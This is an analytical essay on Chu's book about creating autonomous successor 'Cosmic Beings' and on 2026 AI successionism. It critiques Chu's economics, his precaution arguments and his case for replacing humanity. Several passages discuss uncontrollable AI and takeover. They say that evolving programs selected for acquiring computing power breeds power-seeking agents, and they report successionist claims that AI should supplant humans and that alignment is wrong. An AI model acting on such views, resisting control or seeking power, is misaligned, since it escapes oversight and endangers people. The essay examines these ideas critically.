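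The argument also doesn't show that the result would be good. Blind evolution made smallpox too, so by the same reasoning people can make something at least as deadly.

Chu's argument also has a gap about consciousness. Human brains show that living tissue can be conscious, but not that a digital computer can be. This matters greatly because it would be strange to say that a universe full of brilliant machines that experienced nothing fulfilled human purpose. In the Turing Church essay *Let our mind children grow into their cosmic destiny*, Prisco explains that he has since become more open to the idea that digital computers could be conscious.

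Zimmerman expected some readers to dismiss CoBe because they thought artificial intelligence had little chance of ever working. He thought we would have a much better idea of whether it would work within about 25 years, by about 2039. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that people in many circles think self-improving AI systems, with each generation building the next, may be only months away. No existing system is a CoBe, but the objection looks much weaker than it did in 2014, and half of Zimmerman's period remained at the end of 2026.

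### Where the economics comes in

Chu's training as an economist shows most clearly in his account of growth. The futurist Alvin Toffler had described three waves of change: agriculture, industry and information technology. According to 33rd Square, Chu disputed the third, citing economic indicators to argue that computers had only extended the industrial revolution by a few decades. He thought the real third wave would be posthuman.

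An engineer's work can illustrate Chu's claim that human beings are a bottleneck. Suppose she takes ten hours to design a part, five calculating and five deciding what to try. A computer that calculates instantly cuts the job to five hours and doubles her output. Faster computers won't help after that, because only the deciding is left. To speed up the work further, something has to get better at deciding. According to 33rd Square, Chu complained that we were still at the "hunter-gatherer stage" in developing human abilities.

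This is a decent reason to expect more growth from AI than from ordinary computers, but it doesn't justify giving AI control of the world. A machine could make all the engineer's decisions about parts and still belong to her firm.

He also borrowed "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for the way new products and firms ruin old ones. Chu called natural evolution a storm of creative destruction and thought conscious evolution should follow the same strategy "only with more intensity". The analogy fails because people survive the failure of a firm and can share in the benefits of what replaces it. Electric light was bad for candle makers, but a candle maker could buy a lamp and look for other work, and a government could tax the lamp companies to support her in the meantime. If new beings displaced humans entirely, no humans would be left to compensate.

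Chu's complaint about economics itself was about utility maximisation. According to Zimmerman, he saw the modern emphasis on it as a sign that humanity was settling for the life of Nietzsche's "last man", who is comfortable and wants nothing more. Economists would object that utility, in their theory, is only a ranking of whatever a person prefers, so a missionary who gives away everything she owns can maximise it, and so can someone who devotes his life to CoBe. Chu was really criticising comfort as the final goal, and an economist can accept or reject that criticism without changing the theory.

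The most important economic idea in the book is probably competition between experiments. Chu thought that nobody could plan conscious evolution from the top, so he wanted many groups to try many things. Prisco quotes him calling it "a blessing" that no world government was on the horizon. He even wanted religious zealots, political fanatics and scientific cranks, because they keep going when sensible people give up. But he also thought a society could be dangerously fragmented, and favoured a balance.

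Chu illustrated the spirit of evolution with Mao's slogan about letting a hundred flowers bloom. Mao invited criticism under that slogan in 1956 and 1957, and then his party branded more than half a million people as "rightists", many of them for the criticism they had offered. The episode is a poor example of free experiment, though it supports Chu's fear of central power.

The case for many experiments depends on being able to survive the failures. Chu described good practice in science and culture as "find out what is not working and get rid of it", which works well for start-ups and bad theories. With an autonomous being far more intelligent than its makers, getting rid of it may not be possible. Say that 100 laboratories each run a 1% risk of an accident that no one can undo. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such accident is

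1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

More laboratories also raise the chance of a great success. But when a single failure could permanently affect everyone, each additional attempt adds to the danger, and some central control becomes much easier to defend.

### His cautions, and the question of control

Chu was less optimistic than the publisher's text suggests. He distrusted predictions of a smooth path to the Singularity, the point at which technological progress is supposed to become almost unimaginably fast, and he expected conscious evolution to bring "calamities" as well as advances. Zimmerman lists three further cautions. Humanity might fail to create CoBe even if it tried. Transhumanists might be wrong to think that CoBe fits the course of cosmic evolution. And nobody should speak of CoBe as destiny, because twentieth-century totalitarian movements used such talk to justify terrible deeds.

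The possibility that CoBe doesn't fit cosmic evolution weakens his case more than he seems to have acknowledged. If the only reason to create a successor is to serve cosmic evolution, and we may be wrong about what serves it, then we should be slow to take a step we can't reverse. Economists call the benefit of waiting in such cases option value.

Chu didn't always follow his own rule about destiny. In a passage quoted in *About the Book*, he wrote as if the outcome were settled: "The human era as we have known it is coming to an end."

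Neither Zimmerman nor Prisco reports a method for controlling a CoBe or aligning its goals with human ones. Zimmerman says the book has a long section of replies to objections, which may well address this. Still, control is hard to reconcile with the definition of a CoBe as an autonomous being with its own will to evolve, because accepting such a being means agreeing not to steer it.

Chu also called CoBe the last great invention that humans would need to make. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote nearly the same thing about an "ultraintelligent machine", provided that the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The passage Prisco quotes from Chu does not include that condition.

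Chu's preferred method makes the problem harder. If developers ran 1,000 versions of a program, kept the ten that acquired the most computing power, copied them with small changes and repeated the process enough times, they would have programs that are very good at acquiring computing power. Some of these might also care about people, but nothing in the process selected for that. Chu suggested in his Brazilian interview that new agents might be more altruistic than humans. Under his own account of evolution, they would become so only if altruism helped them survive or if somebody deliberately selected for it.

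### Consent and precaution

Zimmerman expected two moral objections. The first was that billions of people would have their lives changed, perhaps for the worse, without their informed consent. The second was that the precautionary principle would forbid work on CoBe until its supporters had dealt with the possible harms.

Chu objected that the precautionary principle would have blocked many of the best inventions of the past 150 years. He had a point, since a strict version of the principle would have stopped a lot of useful technology, and delay harms people too. But caution has also saved people. In the early 1960s, the American regulator Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug thalidomide because she wanted better safety data. In countries that had allowed it, thousands of babies were born with severe deformities.

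The past 150 years are also a biased sample, because humanity survived every technology introduced in that period and people could judge afterward that the risk had been worth taking. If a technology had ended humanity, nobody would be left to record it. The absence of such a disaster is therefore weak evidence about the risk of extinction, which matters most here.

Zimmerman reports no direct reply from Chu to the objection about consent. A defender of Chu could point out that nobody asked the world's permission for the Industrial Revolution, but its inventors weren't trying to replace humanity. Chu accepted that most people would not adopt transhumanism, and in Zimmerman's reading he was in effect appealing to scientific, industrial and financial elites who might commit to it anyway. Appealing to them may be a realistic way to get CoBe built, but it strengthens the objection about consent.

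### The Cosmic View and Prisco's doubts

Chu hoped to motivate people with what he called the Cosmic View, an outlook that would serve some of the purposes of a religion. According to Zimmerman, he saw God as a creative principle at work in cosmic evolution, rather than the Bible's eternal and unchanging Creator. On this view, if humans are made in God's image, they honour God by creating too. Chu also took from Chinese tradition a sense of human limits, to temper the wish to transcend them.

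The Cosmic View has no personal God and no afterlife. To ease the fear of death, Chu recommended making one's interests wider and less personal until the self merges into the whole. Prisco quotes this advice as Chu's, but it closely follows a passage in Bertrand Russell's essay *How to Grow Old*. Russell didn't believe in God and wasn't recommending posthuman successors, so the advice, if it works, doesn't depend on CoBe.

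Prisco admired the book and agreed that creating Cosmic Beings was a duty, but he doubted that something so impersonal could satisfy most people. Chu had seen the problem. He noted that several leaders of the American Revolution were Deists, who believed in a God that doesn't intervene in human affairs, but that Deism never took hold among most Americans. He proposed giving the cosmic God some human-friendly features, much as astronomers add colour to pictures from space telescopes. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the colours usually stand for real differences in the light, whereas Chu would be adding a personality that, on his own view, isn't there. Prisco thought the book had addressed the problem but hadn't solved it.

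Prisco doubted that the Cosmic View could appeal to billions of people. How much this matters depends on whom Chu needed to persuade. A small elite could pursue CoBe without a popular faith, but it would be acting without most people's consent. Getting that consent would require the view to have mass appeal.

Prisco also objected that Chu drew too sharp a line between humans and their successors. He asked what was wrong with "just 'humanity', evolved" and wrote that the "post-humans will be ourselves." He pictured enhanced people and machines with copied human minds blending until nobody could tell them apart, and he compared the change to a child growing up.

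That comparison holds only for some routes. A child who grows up keeps many of her memories and attachments, and a person who changed gradually might do the same. An AI that developers evolved from scratch would have no human life to remember. Chu stressed autonomous beings free of the organic body, which he blamed for craving and aggression, so in drawing a sharp line he was at least honest about what he was proposing. In his later essay on Turing Church, Prisco says that conscious machines "will be our successors" and guesses that biological humans won't exist in a few million years. He has moved closer to Chu on the machines, but he still insists that "we'll live on" through them.

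### Chu and the AI successionists of 2026

Many of Chu's themes have come back in the 2026 debate about AI successionism. Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, believes in a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Chu wrote something very similar in 2014. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", as Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* A bootloader is a small program whose only job is to start a computer's main system.

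Torres's distinction between AI successors and transformed humans helps clarify Chu's position. Autonomous AIs would displace humanity as an invasive species takes over an island, whereas transformed humans would be people who had, for example, uploaded their minds. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out either way, because posthumans would have little reason to spare resources for people they no longer needed.

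Chu is closer to the supporters of AI heirs, but he isn't clearly one of them. A CoBe is autonomous, and he said that we must eventually create a new species to succeed us. But he was also willing to call these beings "transhumans or cyborgs", and a cyborg is partly human. According to 33rd Square, he also warned that people had to start work on their successors soon or lose their role in the economy to machines. Creating successors that are separate from us would only speed up that loss, but the warning makes sense if at least some people can join the new species.

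He also differs from some successionists on alignment. Vox's definition of successionism, which Torres quotes, includes the belief that aligning AI with human values is wrong. Chu prized autonomy, but the passages in the reviews and interviews don't include that belief. Prisco took the book to mean that humanity would not be discarded.

Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that ideas about replacement will spread because they relieve people's distress about AI by presenting the end of human rule as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Chu called it desirable and wanted readers to find the courage to choose their successors as a purpose, but he warned them against treating it as inevitable. In San Francisco in 2026, however, resignation seems to be common. An AI developer told Teslo that rule by a superintelligence was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other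 option and feared extinction more.

Chu seems to have taken little or no part in this debate. No public statement by him about AI or human successors since 2022 has been found, and his current view is unknown.
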